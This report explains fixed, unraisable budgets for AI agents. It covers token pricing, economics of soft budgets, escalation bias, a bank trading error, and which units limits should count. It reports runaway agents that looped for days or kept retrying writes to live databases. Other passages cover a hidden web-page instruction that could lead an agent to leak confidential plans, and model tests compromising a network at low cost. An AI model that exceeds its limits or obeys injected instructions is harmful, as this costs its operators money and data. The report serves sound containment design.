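# Fixed budgets for AI agents: limits that cannot be raised while a task is running

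## What a fixed budget is, and why AI agents are given one

A fixed budget for an AI agent is a limit on the money, computing, actions or permissions the agent may use. Someone sets the limit before the agent starts work, and nobody can raise it until the agent stops. Software outside the agent's model enforces the limit by blocking any step that would exceed it.

Such limits are needed because organisations have changed how they use AI. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes companies moving within about a year from assistants that a person guides to systems that carry out whole workflows by themselves. A person using a chatbot notices what it is doing, but an agent can work and spend money all weekend with nobody watching.

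### How an agent runs up a bill

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Because the model can only write, a programmer turns it into an agent by placing it in a loop and connecting it to tools such as a web search, a code interpreter or a company database. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* includes a working version in about eighty lines of code. The surrounding software sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools. If the model replies with a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply is marked as final or when a rule outside the model stops it.

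Most model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of a word in English. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), which proposes formal resource limits for agents, distinguishes three kinds: input tokens, which the model reads; reasoning tokens, which it generates while working towards an answer; and output tokens, which make up the answer. Anhaia's code uses the prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic: $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

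Those prices look tiny, but the loop multiplies them. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the software has to send the whole history again at every step. By the twentieth step, as Splunk's *The Hidden Cost of Agentic AI* puts it, the customer has paid for the same history twenty times. Suppose the first call contains 2,000 tokens and each step adds another 2,000, of which the model writes 500 and a tool returns the rest. At Anhaia's prices, n steps then cost

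0.003 × n(n + 1) + 0.0075 × n dollars,

where the first term pays for reading and the second for writing. Twenty steps cost $1.41. Forty steps cost $5.22, nearly four times as much for twice the work. Many providers give a discount on text they have processed before, which flattens this curve without removing it.

So the bill depends heavily on the number of steps, which nobody knows at launch because it depends on what the searches turn up, whether the code runs the first time, and how often the model goes back over its own work. According to Elastic's *Why your AI bill tripled while token prices fell 75%*, researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that an identical task could cost up to thirty times as much in one run as in another. The typical difference is smaller, and Elastic has a reason to stress the point because it sells monitoring software. But even a much smaller difference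 would make a price quoted in advance little better than a guess.

### Four properties

In this report, a budget is fixed if it meets four conditions. First, someone sets the cap, the number at which use must stop, before the run begins. (A run is one execution of the agent, from launch to final stop.) Second, software other than the model, called the enforcer, counts the use. Third, the enforcer refuses any step that would take the total past the cap. Fourth, nobody can raise the cap until the run ends, including the person who chose it.

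Ye and Tan give each resource *i* a budget b_i, write c_i(t) for the amount the agent has used by time t, and require that c_i(t) ≤ b_i for every resource at every moment. In a fixed budget, b_i is a constant. If someone can change it during the run, it becomes b_i(t), which may rise as the agent uses more, and the inequality no longer shows at launch how much the run could use.

The rule only prohibits raising the cap during a run, so a person can still cancel the run early. Once the run is over, the same person may start a new one on the same task with a larger cap.

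For example, a research agent might be asked to compare battery-recycling rules in several countries, with a cap of $10 and the costs worked out above. After 56 steps, it has less than a cent left. Step 57 would cost about 35 cents, so the enforcer refuses it and the run ends. The user keeps whatever the agent has saved by then, which may be a finished comparison or a folder of notes with no conclusion.

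Now suppose the $10 figure appears only in the agent's instructions, as "spend no more than $10 on this". This is an advisory budget, and step 57 goes ahead unless the model stops on its own, which it often will not do. Ye and Tan point to earlier experiments in which language models overran the token limits in their prompts, particularly when the limits were tight. A model also cannot directly track its spending unless the software reports it.

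With a raisable budget, the enforcer pauses the run at $10, and the user receives a message saying that another $5 would buy twelve more steps. The user can look at the notes, judge whether twelve steps are likely to finish the job, and pay or decline. This is an attractive arrangement, and many products offer it.

The common phrase "hard cap" can refer to either of these last two cases. Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that paid online services should by default cut a customer off at a set monthly sum, because someone who is asleep won't see a warning email sent at midnight. He expects most customers to prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more, but he also wants a clearly labelled checkbox that removes the cap. His cap is hard because the service enforces it, but it would be fixed only if customers could not use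 the checkbox while an agent was running.

Some of the loosest raisable limits rise automatically. Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the billing-software firm Maxio, told Fortune (2026) that one of his agents had spent $1,000 over a weekend. He had set the agent's prepaid wallet to charge his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out (Churchill, 2026, *The token wallet that refilled itself*), so the amount in the settings did not limit his spending. Jenkins was fairly relaxed about the sum.

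### Two runaway agents

People who argue for limits on agents usually cite larger bills than that one. Two cases come up often, and the differences between them matter when designing a limit.

In the better-known case, a team deployed four agents to do market research, and two of them began asking each other for clarification. One asked for more detail, the other replied with further instructions, and the first expanded its text and asked for confirmation. The exchange went on for eleven days and cost $47,000. Ye and Tan, who open their paper with this case, note that the system had no stop conditions, no budget limit and no live monitoring of cost. They compared eight widely used toolkits for building agents and found that all eight could limit how many times a loop repeats, but none had a built-in budget in money.

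The story comes from a first-person post on Medium, which the outlet Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names the engineer who published it as Teja Kusireddy, and Data Party THU reposted the first-person version in *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*. The other accounts retell the same story, so having several of them doesn't make it more credible. They also differ on whether the team discovered the loss from an invoice or a dashboard.

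A bigger problem is that the weekly bills do not add up to $47,000. Anhaia gives them as $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which total $25,658 and leave more than $21,000 unexplained. Spending after the fourth week could account for the difference, but the summary in ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) puts the whole $47,000 within four weeks. ZenML also attributes the case to GetOnStack, a company that later built a platform for running agents safely and so had a product to sell to readers alarmed by the story. A loop of this kind is believable, but the exact figure rests on the word of one interested party.

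The second case, which involved no attacker, comes from Mandiant's report of September 2026. Pogorelec (2026) brought it to a wider audience in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) relays the details in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial-services company had assigned an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger, with permission to read and write directly in the billing databases. The agent reached a corrupted empty value, the tool that should have formatted the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record. It made more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions.

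This case comes from a more reliable source, since Mandiant investigates incidents professionally and based the report on its own and Google's field observations. But outsiders cannot check it because the company is anonymous, and Google has a commercial interest because it sells cloud services and security to the firms that read such reports. The figures imply an average of about $3.30 a call. At Anhaia's prices, a single call would have to contain about a million tokens to cost that much, so either the agent was using a more expensive model with a very long history or the charges covered something besides text, and Churchill does not explain which.

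The difference in speed matters more than the similar totals. An email alert would have been enough to end the eleven-day loop if somebody had read it within a day or two. It would have done little for the accounting firm, whose agent was making more than four calls a second. Only an automatic refusal could have stopped that agent in time. At the average rate, a $100 cap would have cut it off after about thirty calls, within seconds. But the cap would not have protected the ledger during those seconds, because the agent had permission to write in live databases. A budget may therefore need to cover permissions as well as dollars.

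Neither story is evidence that a budget should be *fixed*. A budget that could be raised would have stopped both agents just as quickly. Someone would then have been told that the agent had reached its limit, seen that two programs were asking each other for clarification, and presumably declined to pay for more. The runaway cases are good evidence for setting a cap in advance, counting usage outside the model and refusing the next step, but the ban on raising the cap needs a separate justification.

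### Older forms of the idea

Part of that justification comes from computer science, where the question of whether to fix the limit beforehand is much older than language models. An *anytime algorithm* can be interrupted at any moment and returns the best answer it has found so far. A *contract algorithm* is told before it starts how much computing time it will have. It delivers an answer if it gets all of that time, but may have nothing useful if someone interrupts it early. The advantage is that it can plan. If it knows it has exactly ten minutes, it can divide them sensibly among the parts of a problem, which it couldn't do if it might have two minutes or an hour.

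In *Composing Real-Time Systems* (1991), Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed how much it can help to know the limit in advance. Someone who has a contract algorithm but doesn't know the deadline can run it for one minute, then start afresh with two, then four, then eight, keeping the latest finished answer. The worst case is an interruption just before a run finishes. If it comes just before the end of the fifteenth minute, the eight-minute run is incomplete and the best available answer took four minutes, slightly more than a quarter of the elapsed time. Not knowing the limit in advance therefore wastes at most about three quarters of the computing time.

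Ye and Tan argue that a budget set in advance turns an agent based on a language model into a contract algorithm. The comparison holds only partly, because a contract algorithm is designed to finish within its time, whereas an enforcer cuts an agent off whether or not the agent has planned for it. The research agent with $10 gains from knowing its limit if it sets aside the last dollar for writing up. If it spends the whole sum on searching, it is cut off before it can write up and may have no usable result, like a contract algorithm stopped early.

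Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for limits on safety grounds. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed developing advanced AI as a collection of services, each performing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time, instead of as a single agent pursuing open-ended goals. A system with a defined task and budget has less room to do large-scale harm than one that can keep acquiring whatever is useful to it. Drexler's proposal is more about how to structure the work than about who may change a budget during a task, so someone could accept all of it and still want the option of raising a budget partway through.

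The button for raising the limit is useful because, by the 57th step, the user of the research agent knows far more than at launch about how good the notes are, how much work remains and whether the sources helped. A fixed budget prevents the user from acting on that knowledge until the run is over, even when another dollar would finish a report worth fifty dollars. Choosing one therefore makes sense only when its benefits outweigh the loss of that option.

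## Why people raise limits mid-run, and what refusing to do so buys

Raising a limit partway through a run is often sensible, since the money already spent is gone either way. The problem arises earlier, when people who expect the limit to be raised choose which tasks to start.

### The soft budget constraint

In 1979, the Hungarian economist János Kornai described this problem in the state-owned firms of socialist Eastern Europe. These firms faced no real threat of bankruptcy, and their managers paid little attention to profit because they expected the state to cover any losses. Each firm had a budget, but the budget did not restrain it. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint.

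Eric Maskin's *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (1996) defines a budget as soft when the funder cannot hold an enterprise to it and the enterprise ends up with more money than the funder would have thought worth committing at the start. The definition applies well beyond socialism. If the user of a research agent pays for twelve more steps because the notes are surprisingly good, she is doing something she would gladly have agreed to at launch, so her budget is raisable but not soft in Maskin's sense.

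Most early explanations were political, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a lender who cares only about profit can end up in the same position. Economists have since applied the idea widely, and *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Maskin, Kornai and Roland, 2003) surveys the subject.

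In the 1995 model, an entrepreneur asks a bank for a loan. A good project needs one unit of capital and pays off after one period. A poor project needs two units and two periods, and it returns nothing if it stops halfway. The entrepreneur knows which kind she has, but the bank finds out only after lending the first unit.

Suppose a completed poor project returns more than one unit but less than two. The bank would not have agreed to lend two units for it. But once the first unit is spent, the bank can either accept the loss or lend a second unit that will bring back more than one, so it lends. The entrepreneur foresees this and applies, because she gains from a completed project even when the bank doesn't, perhaps in reputation or in money she can divert to herself. The bank could announce beforehand that it will refuse the second loan, but she has no reason to believe it, because both of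 them will prefer to continue when the time comes.

### The arithmetic of refusing

The same problem can arise with an agent. Suppose a quick task finishes in one $100 stage, while a slow task needs two such stages and produces a result worth $150. The budget setter, the person who chooses the cap, cannot tell them apart at launch and has allowed $100, which is enough only for a quick task.

When the slow task reaches its $100 limit, another $100 will buy a result worth $150. Paying is $50 better than stopping, so the budget setter raises the limit. The whole task then costs $200 and loses $50, whereas refusing would have lost the $100 already spent.

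Once a task is under way, refusing to raise its limit is the worse choice. Refusing can save money only by deterring people from starting slow tasks. If people expect top-ups and submit 100 slow tasks, raising the limit every time loses $5,000. Under a fixed budget, each slow task that still starts loses $100, so the total loss is $10,000 if all 100 start and $5,000 if half do. The fixed budget therefore loses less only if it deters more than half of them.

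The figure of one half comes from the prices in the example. If the stages cost a and b and the result is worth v, the budget setter will want to continue whenever v > b, and the task as a whole loses money whenever v < a + b. When both are true, a fixed budget wins if the share of slow tasks it deters is greater than

(v − b) / a.

If each stage costs $100, a fixed budget is justified only if it deters at least 10% of people from starting a task whose result is worth $110. For a task that nearly breaks even, with a result worth $190, the share rises to 90%. Fixed budgets are therefore easiest to justify for tasks that are far from worthwhile.

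This calculation leaves out slow tasks that are worth doing. A two-stage task worth $300 gains $100 if it finishes and loses $100 if a fixed cap stops it halfway. Dewatripont and Maskin add projects like this in the last part of their paper and find that when lenders cannot provide a second loan, capable entrepreneurs switch to quick, only moderately profitable projects. The economy can settle into that pattern even though there is a better stable outcome in which banks finance the long projects too. An organisation that gave every agent a small fixed budget might similarly end up with many small tasks.

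### Why a lock differs from an empty bank

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, budgets become hard without a lock when capital is spread among many small banks. The first bank has nothing left to lend, so the entrepreneur has to persuade a second bank, which cannot see how carefully the first one supervised the project.

The second bank's ignorance makes the project worth less. Suppose the project returns R with probability p, which depends on the first bank's supervision, and otherwise returns nothing. To recover its one unit on average, the second bank must receive 1/p whenever the project succeeds. The first bank then keeps R − 1/p from a success instead of R, so it has less reason to supervise, and p falls. If the expected return, after the cost of supervision, drops below one unit, finishing the project is no longer profitable and the refusal is believable.

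A locked cap on an agent works differently, because finishing the task is still worth $50 after the enforcer stops the run. A user who has saved the first stage's work can start a new run with another $100 and complete the task. The budget setter then pays for the second stage after all. A user who expects this has no reason to hold back unless restarting is also difficult or costly.

The banking model helps explain why some budgets are so soft. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that a central lender in a planned economy is too liquid, since it can print money to refinance a project. The prepaid wallet that Maxio's chief executive had set to refill from his card works the same way on a small scale. A prepaid balance with no card attached is closer to the small bank, because somebody has to find more money.

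A reputation for refusing might also work. Maskin acknowledges that a central bank known to be tough could deter slow projects, and that the models assume that such a reputation fails without explaining why. A company that runs thousands of agent tasks a month could earn this reputation, since its staff would soon learn whether requests for more money succeed. Someone who runs an agent twice a week has little chance to build one, so a software lock may be a useful substitute.

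### Who could be deterred?

A threat to stop a project deters only people who would be worse off if it stopped than if they had never started. In the 1995 model, entrepreneurs who still gain something from a terminated project apply for loans even if the bank firmly refuses to extend the loans. Whether a fixed limit on an AI agent deters anyone therefore depends on who loses when a run ends early. That could be the person who submitted the task, the team that designed the agent, or the model itself, if its developers trained it under a limit.

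An employee who sends a doubtful task to an agent on the company's account loses very little. If the cap stops the run, she has wasted a few minutes and may still have useful notes, so the cap doesn't discourage her from trying. She would be more careful if the cost came out of her own team's allowance or if she had to wait a week before trying again.

She would also need to know that the task was slow. The entrepreneur in the model knows this, but a person using an agent often doesn't, since the same task can cost far more in one run than in another. If she cannot tell slow tasks from quick ones, a fixed budget may deter her from starting either kind, including some tasks that would have been profitable.

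The team designing the agent is a more promising candidate. Dewatripont and Maskin describe a variant in which a project's length depends on effort that the lender cannot observe. The threat of termination pushes the entrepreneur to finish early, without the lender having to pay her a bonus for speed. Designers can make this kind of effort by shortening the history that the agent sends at each step, stopping it from repeating failed searches, or making it save a usable draft before refining anything. Customers who always top up pay for the agent's waste themselves, but if customers' caps hold, a wasteful agent delivers unfinished work and its makers lose business.

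A supplier may even prefer to stay inefficient. Maskin summarises a 1993 model by the economist Ilya Segal in which a monopoly turns down an investment that would cost it nothing and make it profitable, because the government values its output and will pay a subsidy larger than the profit it gives up. A company that depends on a single supplier of agents is in a similar position to that government. Segal's result disappears when there are enough competing firms, since an inefficient firm can no longer count on a rescue. Competition between suppliers might therefore discourage some of the inefficiency that a fixed budget is supposed to discourage. But one customer's cap will hardly change how a supplier designs a product for thousands of others.

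A fixed cap affects a model differently during training than afterwards. Suppose developers train a model on many tasks, stop every attempt at the same cap and give no credit for unfinished work. Training would then favour habits that lead to finished work within the cap. That pressure would be weaker if the developers extended the cap whenever an attempt ran long. Once training is over, stopping a run does not alter the model, so a company that buys access to a finished model and adds a fixed cap cannot expect the cap to produce those habits.

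If none of the three changes what they do, the argument from deterrence fails. In the worked example, the fixed budget would then double the loss on every slow task, from $50 to $100. Nobody can work out from theory how many tasks a cap will deter, but an organisation could find out by giving some teams fixed budgets and others raisable ones, then comparing the tasks they submit.

### Whether people judge worse at the limit

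The argument so far assumes that people calculate correctly when they raise a limit. A fixed budget could also be worthwhile if they tend to miscalculate then, because they have already put money and pride into the task. This second argument requires only that people judge better before a run than when it reaches its limit, and doesn't depend on deterring anyone.

Psychologists call the suspected error escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it. The classic experiment is in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976). Participants imagined running a company's finances. Some chose whether to give $10 million of development money to the company's consumer products or its industrial products, while others read that somebody else had chosen. In each group, half then saw five years of results in which the chosen products had become profitable,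 and half saw results in which they were still losing money. Everyone then divided another $20 million between the two kinds of products. Participants gave much more to the failing products when they had chosen them themselves, although the financial prospects were the same either way and responsibility should not have mattered.

Some later studies have reproduced the result and others have not. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), used Staw's scenario with 365 Polish speakers, one and a half times the original sample. They found no escalation, and participants put more money into whichever products looked more promising. The sample gave the study an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.26 standard deviations. However, the researchers left out a step from the 1976 experiment, in which participants responsible for the first choice wrote a short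 justification of it. Having to defend a decision in writing might be part of what makes people cling to it.

A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, rebuilt the experiment to the standards of experimental economics and varied whether bad news came with a financial loss. Participants reacted differently to bad news when it involved a loss and they had made the original investment themselves. Someone whose own agent has just used up its budget without producing anything useful is in a similar position.

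The broader sunk cost effect occurs when people let money or effort they cannot recover influence what they do next. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had participants work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for one that was plainly better. Most accepted, but 23% kept the worse ticket. The researchers attribute about a third of the effect to people's tendency to overvalue things merely because they own them, which leaves roughly 15% of participants who apparently kept the ticket because they had worked for it.

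The broader research is not very consistent. A 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, covering more than 160 studies, found strong evidence linking escalation to money and time already spent. But Białek and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which participants showed a sunk cost effect in imaginary scenarios, while past investment made the same people less willing to continue in decisions they actually had to make. A fixed budget doesn't help people who give up too early, and it stops some runs that people would have been right to continue.

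A more basic objection is that continuing is often rational. A task that has used up most of its expected cost is usually close to done, so finishing it costs little compared with what the result is worth. Some of the experiments failed to separate money already spent from closeness to completion, because the projects with more spent on them were also nearer completion. In the $150 task, an observer might diagnose escalation when the budget setter pays another $100 for a task that is bound to lose money overall, but paying is correct at that point.

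If people escalate because they were responsible for the first decision, an alternative to banning limit increases is to have someone else make the second. Kenneth Dunegan, a management researcher at Cleveland State University, tested this advice in a working organisation, because most earlier evidence came from students in controlled settings, and found conditional support for it. With an agent, requests for more money could go to a colleague who did not launch the run, so that a good task could still be finished.

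### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

Escalation takes time to develop because a person must first have invested something. People also approve requests at a limit simply because a dialog box appears and they want to get on with their work. The best-documented example comes from a bank's trading floor.

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for the dollar value. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so the system created a $444 billion order for 349 different shares. The trader checked a field that normally displayed the basket's value, but a price feed was down and the software had substituted a price of −1. The field therefore showed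 −58,000,000, almost exactly what the trader expected.

The software then displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up, with only the first 18 lines visible. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, 65 were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all with one button, without scrolling down. The trader then clicked OK on a second box, which gave the total value of what remained, about $196 billion.

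| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value | Could the trader override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248bn | No |
| The trading system did not accept them, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn | No |
| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163bn | No, but a monitoring desk could release them |
| They remained free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn | Nothing was blocking them |

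The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled everything about 14 minutes after placing the order. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. The bank lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the PRA another £33.9 million.

The human safeguards worked poorly. The soft blocks stopped nothing, although one applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. With the price feed down, that warning could not show the basket's value. The desk responsible for monitoring live orders was short-staffed, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. Another team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had fixed it.

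The hard blocks worked, but they applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, so many enormous orders below those limits went through. Citigroup's New York desk had also limited the value of a whole basket since 2013, with a hard block that stood at $4 billion by 2022. According to the FCA, the same block in London would have cancelled the entire order. That limit was nearly 70 times the size of the trade the trader intended and less than a hundredth of the one entered. A hard limit can therefore leave plenty of room for ordinary work and still stop a mistake like this.

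The case supports preventing the person at the screen from lifting a limit alone, but it doesn't prove that nobody should be able to lift one. The hard blocks protected the bank because the trader could not override them. A block that a senior colleague could lift after a phone call would probably have prevented the loss too, because the colleague would have asked why anyone was selling $444 billion of shares. The pop-up was also badly designed, and one accident cannot show how often traders were right to dismiss a warning.

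Citigroup itself could still change its limits, and one earlier change made the accident worse. An automatic control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order began. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile, staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the setting for the next two years. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders and reduced the amount sold. The bank put it back to 5% four days after the accident.

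## What the limit counts: money, compute, actions and permissions

Citigroup's hard blocks applied to each stock separately, but the danger lay in the basket as a whole. Anyone who limits an AI agent must also choose what to count. A dollar cap protects whoever pays the bill, but it may not prevent other damage, because an agent can delete a customer database for about a cent.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, can limit tests by most of the usual units. According to the institute's *Setting Limits*, users can cap the model's cost, its tokens, calls to the model, messages in the conversation, and two measures of time. When a test reaches a cap, Inspect ends it and scores whatever the agent has produced, nearly always as incorrect.

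### Money and tokens

A dollar limit suits a budget setter who wants to avoid a surprise bill, since one figure covers models with very different prices. Deciding which spending to count is harder. Inspect calculates cost by multiplying the tokens used by prices the user supplies, so a $2 cap covers what the model reads and writes, but not a database query or a flight that the agent pays for. The accounting agent in Mandiant's report ran up its $50,000 on paid services, so this kind of cap might have missed part of the bill. Ye and Tan cover such spending by giving external costs a separate budget, $5 in their example.

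Inspect also doesn't count the cost of any second model that checks the agent's tool requests. This is sensible, because otherwise careful checks would use up the agent's allowance, but it means the total cost can exceed the cap.

A token cap stays the same when prices change, and it suits an organisation that runs a model on its own machines and is not billed per token. It limits compute only loosely, because a large model uses far more compute per token than a small one.

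The effect of a token cap also depends on which tokens it counts. In the battery-recycling example, where each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, a cap of 100,000 tokens of all kinds stops the agent after nine steps, at a cost of 34 cents. The same cap on output tokens alone allows 200 steps, at a cost of $122, because it doesn't count the growing history that is resent at each step. Inspect accepts either kind of cap, or a formula that combines them. Counting each input token as a fifth of an output token, the ratio of their prices in the example, would make the token cap equivalent to a dollar cap.

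An operating system can also limit processor time directly. The Linux manual's *getrlimit(2)* page describes a cap, in seconds, on the processor time that a process (a running program) may use. The system kills the process when it reaches the hard limit. This would stop a stuck calculation on the user's own computer, but it would miss most of the computing for an agent that uses a hosted model, which runs on the provider's machines. The cap also applies to each process separately, so a program that starts ten others can use many times the cap in total.

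### Model calls, messages and time

A cap on model calls is easy to understand and stops most loops, including cheap ones that would take days to exhaust a dollar budget. In Inspect, one call is known as a turn, and the Institute uses a cap of 300 turns as an example. But turns vary widely in price. In the battery-recycling example, the first turn costs about 1.4 cents, the 300th costs $1.81, and all 300 cost $273 in total.

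A cap on messages also counts the replies from tools, so an agent usually reaches it sooner than it would reach the same cap on turns. The cap measures the length of the conversation rather than the amount of work, so if the software replaces old messages with a summary, the count can fall and the agent can keep working.

Both units also fail to measure how much an agent does in each turn. A single turn can request several tools, and one request can run a script that changes thousands of files. Inspect has no built-in cap on tool calls, although developers can write their own.

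A limit on clock time stops an agent that is stuck waiting for a hung command. The command uses no tokens and costs nothing, so the agent could wait a week without approaching a limit on dollars, tokens or turns. A one-day limit would also have cut short the market-research agents' eleven-day exchange, but even a one-hour limit would have been too late to stop the accounting agent.

A clock limit can penalize an agent for time spent waiting for a busy provider or for a person to approve a request. Inspect therefore offers a second measure, working time, which excludes such waits. However, programs that the agent has left running in the background can continue without using up working time while Inspect treats the agent as waiting. The Institute advises always setting a clock limit as well, and its example allows ten minutes of work within thirty minutes on the clock.

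### Counting the actions that matter

Ye and Tan's sample contract allows 50 calls to outside services. Those could be 50 weather lookups or 50 bank transfers, so anyone setting a budget to limit damage needs to count dangerous actions separately.

For payments, a cap on the total amount limits losses most directly. If an agent can pay out at most $200 during a run, it can't lose more than $200 that way. A cap on each payment is much weaker without a cap on the total, because a $50 maximum still permits a thousand payments of $50. Citigroup's limits on each stock were weak for the same reason. Even a cap on the total misses commitments that cost little today but more later, such as a $1 trial subscription that renews at $500 a month.

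For messages, the number of recipients matters more than the number of messages sent, because one email to a mailing list can reach ten thousand people. A cap on recipients limits spam and embarrassment but does little to prevent leaks, since one email to one person can give away a confidential file.

Deletions are harder to count. One command can remove a single file or a folder containing a million, so the enforcer would have to count files rather than commands. Even then, the number of files may be the wrong measure, because losing one file that has no backup may do far more harm than losing a thousand that are backed up.

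These caps track harm more closely than dollar limits do, but they work only if the enforcer can recognise each action. That is easy when the agent has to use a dedicated "send payment" tool. If the agent can write and run its own code, a single script may carry out payments, emails and deletions that a counter of tool calls would record as one call. Counting consequential actions therefore requires first restricting how an agent can take them.

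### Money and compute as measures of harm

The amount an agent spends is often a poor measure of the harm it does. Reading ten thousand public documents may cost hundreds of dollars and hurt nobody, while deleting a database takes one short request.

A spending cap helps against harm that takes sustained effort, such as writing thousands of personalised scam emails or searching a network for weaknesses, but how much it helps depends on what that effort costs. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers attacks on a hardened test network by models with their safeguards disabled. The Institute's accompanying blog post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), puts the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's compromise of that network at $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) estimates that the quickest run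 cost $50. A company might well allow an agent $200 for a long programming job, so a cap high enough for useful work can also be high enough for serious harm.

A fixed spending cap lets an agent do more as AI gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports work by the research group Epoch AI on the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. At that rate, an agent with a $100 cap could buy after a year what cost about $1,300 when the cap was set. A harmful task that first cost $200, twice the cap, would cost about $15 by then if its price fell at the same rate.

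The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches that level, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to less than fivefold a year two years later. This is unfortunate for safety because the people who set budgets understand the newest abilities least. However, Epoch's tests did not include hacking or fraud, where prices may change differently.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found a fall of five to ten times a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a fall of only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, a $100 cap would buy as much after a year as about $167 did at the start. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, but had too little data to test Epoch's figure.

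The two figures differ partly because Epoch tracked the cheapest route to a fixed score, whereas Zhu estimated how posted prices changed across the whole market with capability held constant. Zhu's figure may be the better guide for ordinary budgeting, but the cheapest route matters more for misuse because someone who wants to do harm can look for it.

Zhu also found that the price of any one model falls by only about 7% a year. Almost all of the improvement comes from new models that do more for a similar price. If a company kept its agent on the same model, a $100 cap would buy about as much after a year as $107 did at the start, but switching to a newer model could immediately make the cap far looser. It therefore makes sense to review a dollar cap when the model changes.

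### Permissions that can only shrink

Permissions, unlike the other limits, set a cap of zero on every action they do not allow. An agent without access to a payment system cannot make payments, however cheap its tokens become. This protection lasts as long as the agent cannot break the software that enforces it.

Agents often need a permission for only part of a run. Suppose the battery-recycling agent has to compare public rules with a company's confidential plans. It could download the rules, give up its internet connection, and only then open the plans. A malicious instruction hidden in one of the web pages could no longer make the agent send the plans to a stranger. A fixed budget allows the agent to give up a permission, since it rules out only increases. But the agent then can't go back online for a page it forgot.

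Operating systems have offered one-way limits for years. Linux gives each process a soft limit, which the system enforces, and a hard limit, which is the highest value the soft limit can take. An ordinary process can lower its hard limit but cannot raise it. A process with special privileges can raise it, so the limit is secure only if the agent's software runs without those privileges.

Those limits apply to quantities such as memory, file size and the number of open files. Linux can also restrict kinds of action, using a feature called seccomp. Programs rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and connect to networks, and a seccomp filter determines which of these requests the kernel will carry out. According to the Linux manual's *seccomp(2)* page, a running program can add filters if its existing filters permit that. If the filters give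 different results, the kernel applies the strictest one, and any programs started by the filtered program inherit its filters. A program can't remove a filter after installing it (Kerrisk, 2023, *Seccomp*).

A seccomp filter can check which request a program is making, but it cannot follow a pointer to text elsewhere in memory, so it can forbid a program to open files but can't allow one file name and forbid another. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that seccomp filtering "isn't a sandbox" by itself. A filter can also pass a decision to a supervising program, which might refuse a request now and accept it ten minutes later. The agent's permissions can therefore grow while the filter stays in place.

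OpenBSD, another operating system, has a simpler version. According to its *pledge(2)* manual page, a program lists which of about three dozen groups of abilities it will need and loses the rest. It can give up more later but can never regain any. Most violations kill the program immediately. But if the program is allowed to start other programs, those begin with no such restrictions unless the first program has set some for them. An agent that runs commands on a computer starts new programs all the time, so its designers would need to close that gap.

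Agents also use online services, which the operating system on the user's computer does not control. These services often rely on access tokens, which are digital keys, unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes an internet standard for keys that list the tools an agent may use and the values it may give them. One key might allow payments of up to $50 to a named supplier. An agent can give a sub-agent a copy with the same or narrower powers, but never wider ones. The service can check the whole chain of copies without contacting whoever issued the original. *Macaroons*, an earlier paper from Google, describes a similar key, to which people can add restrictions as they pass it on.

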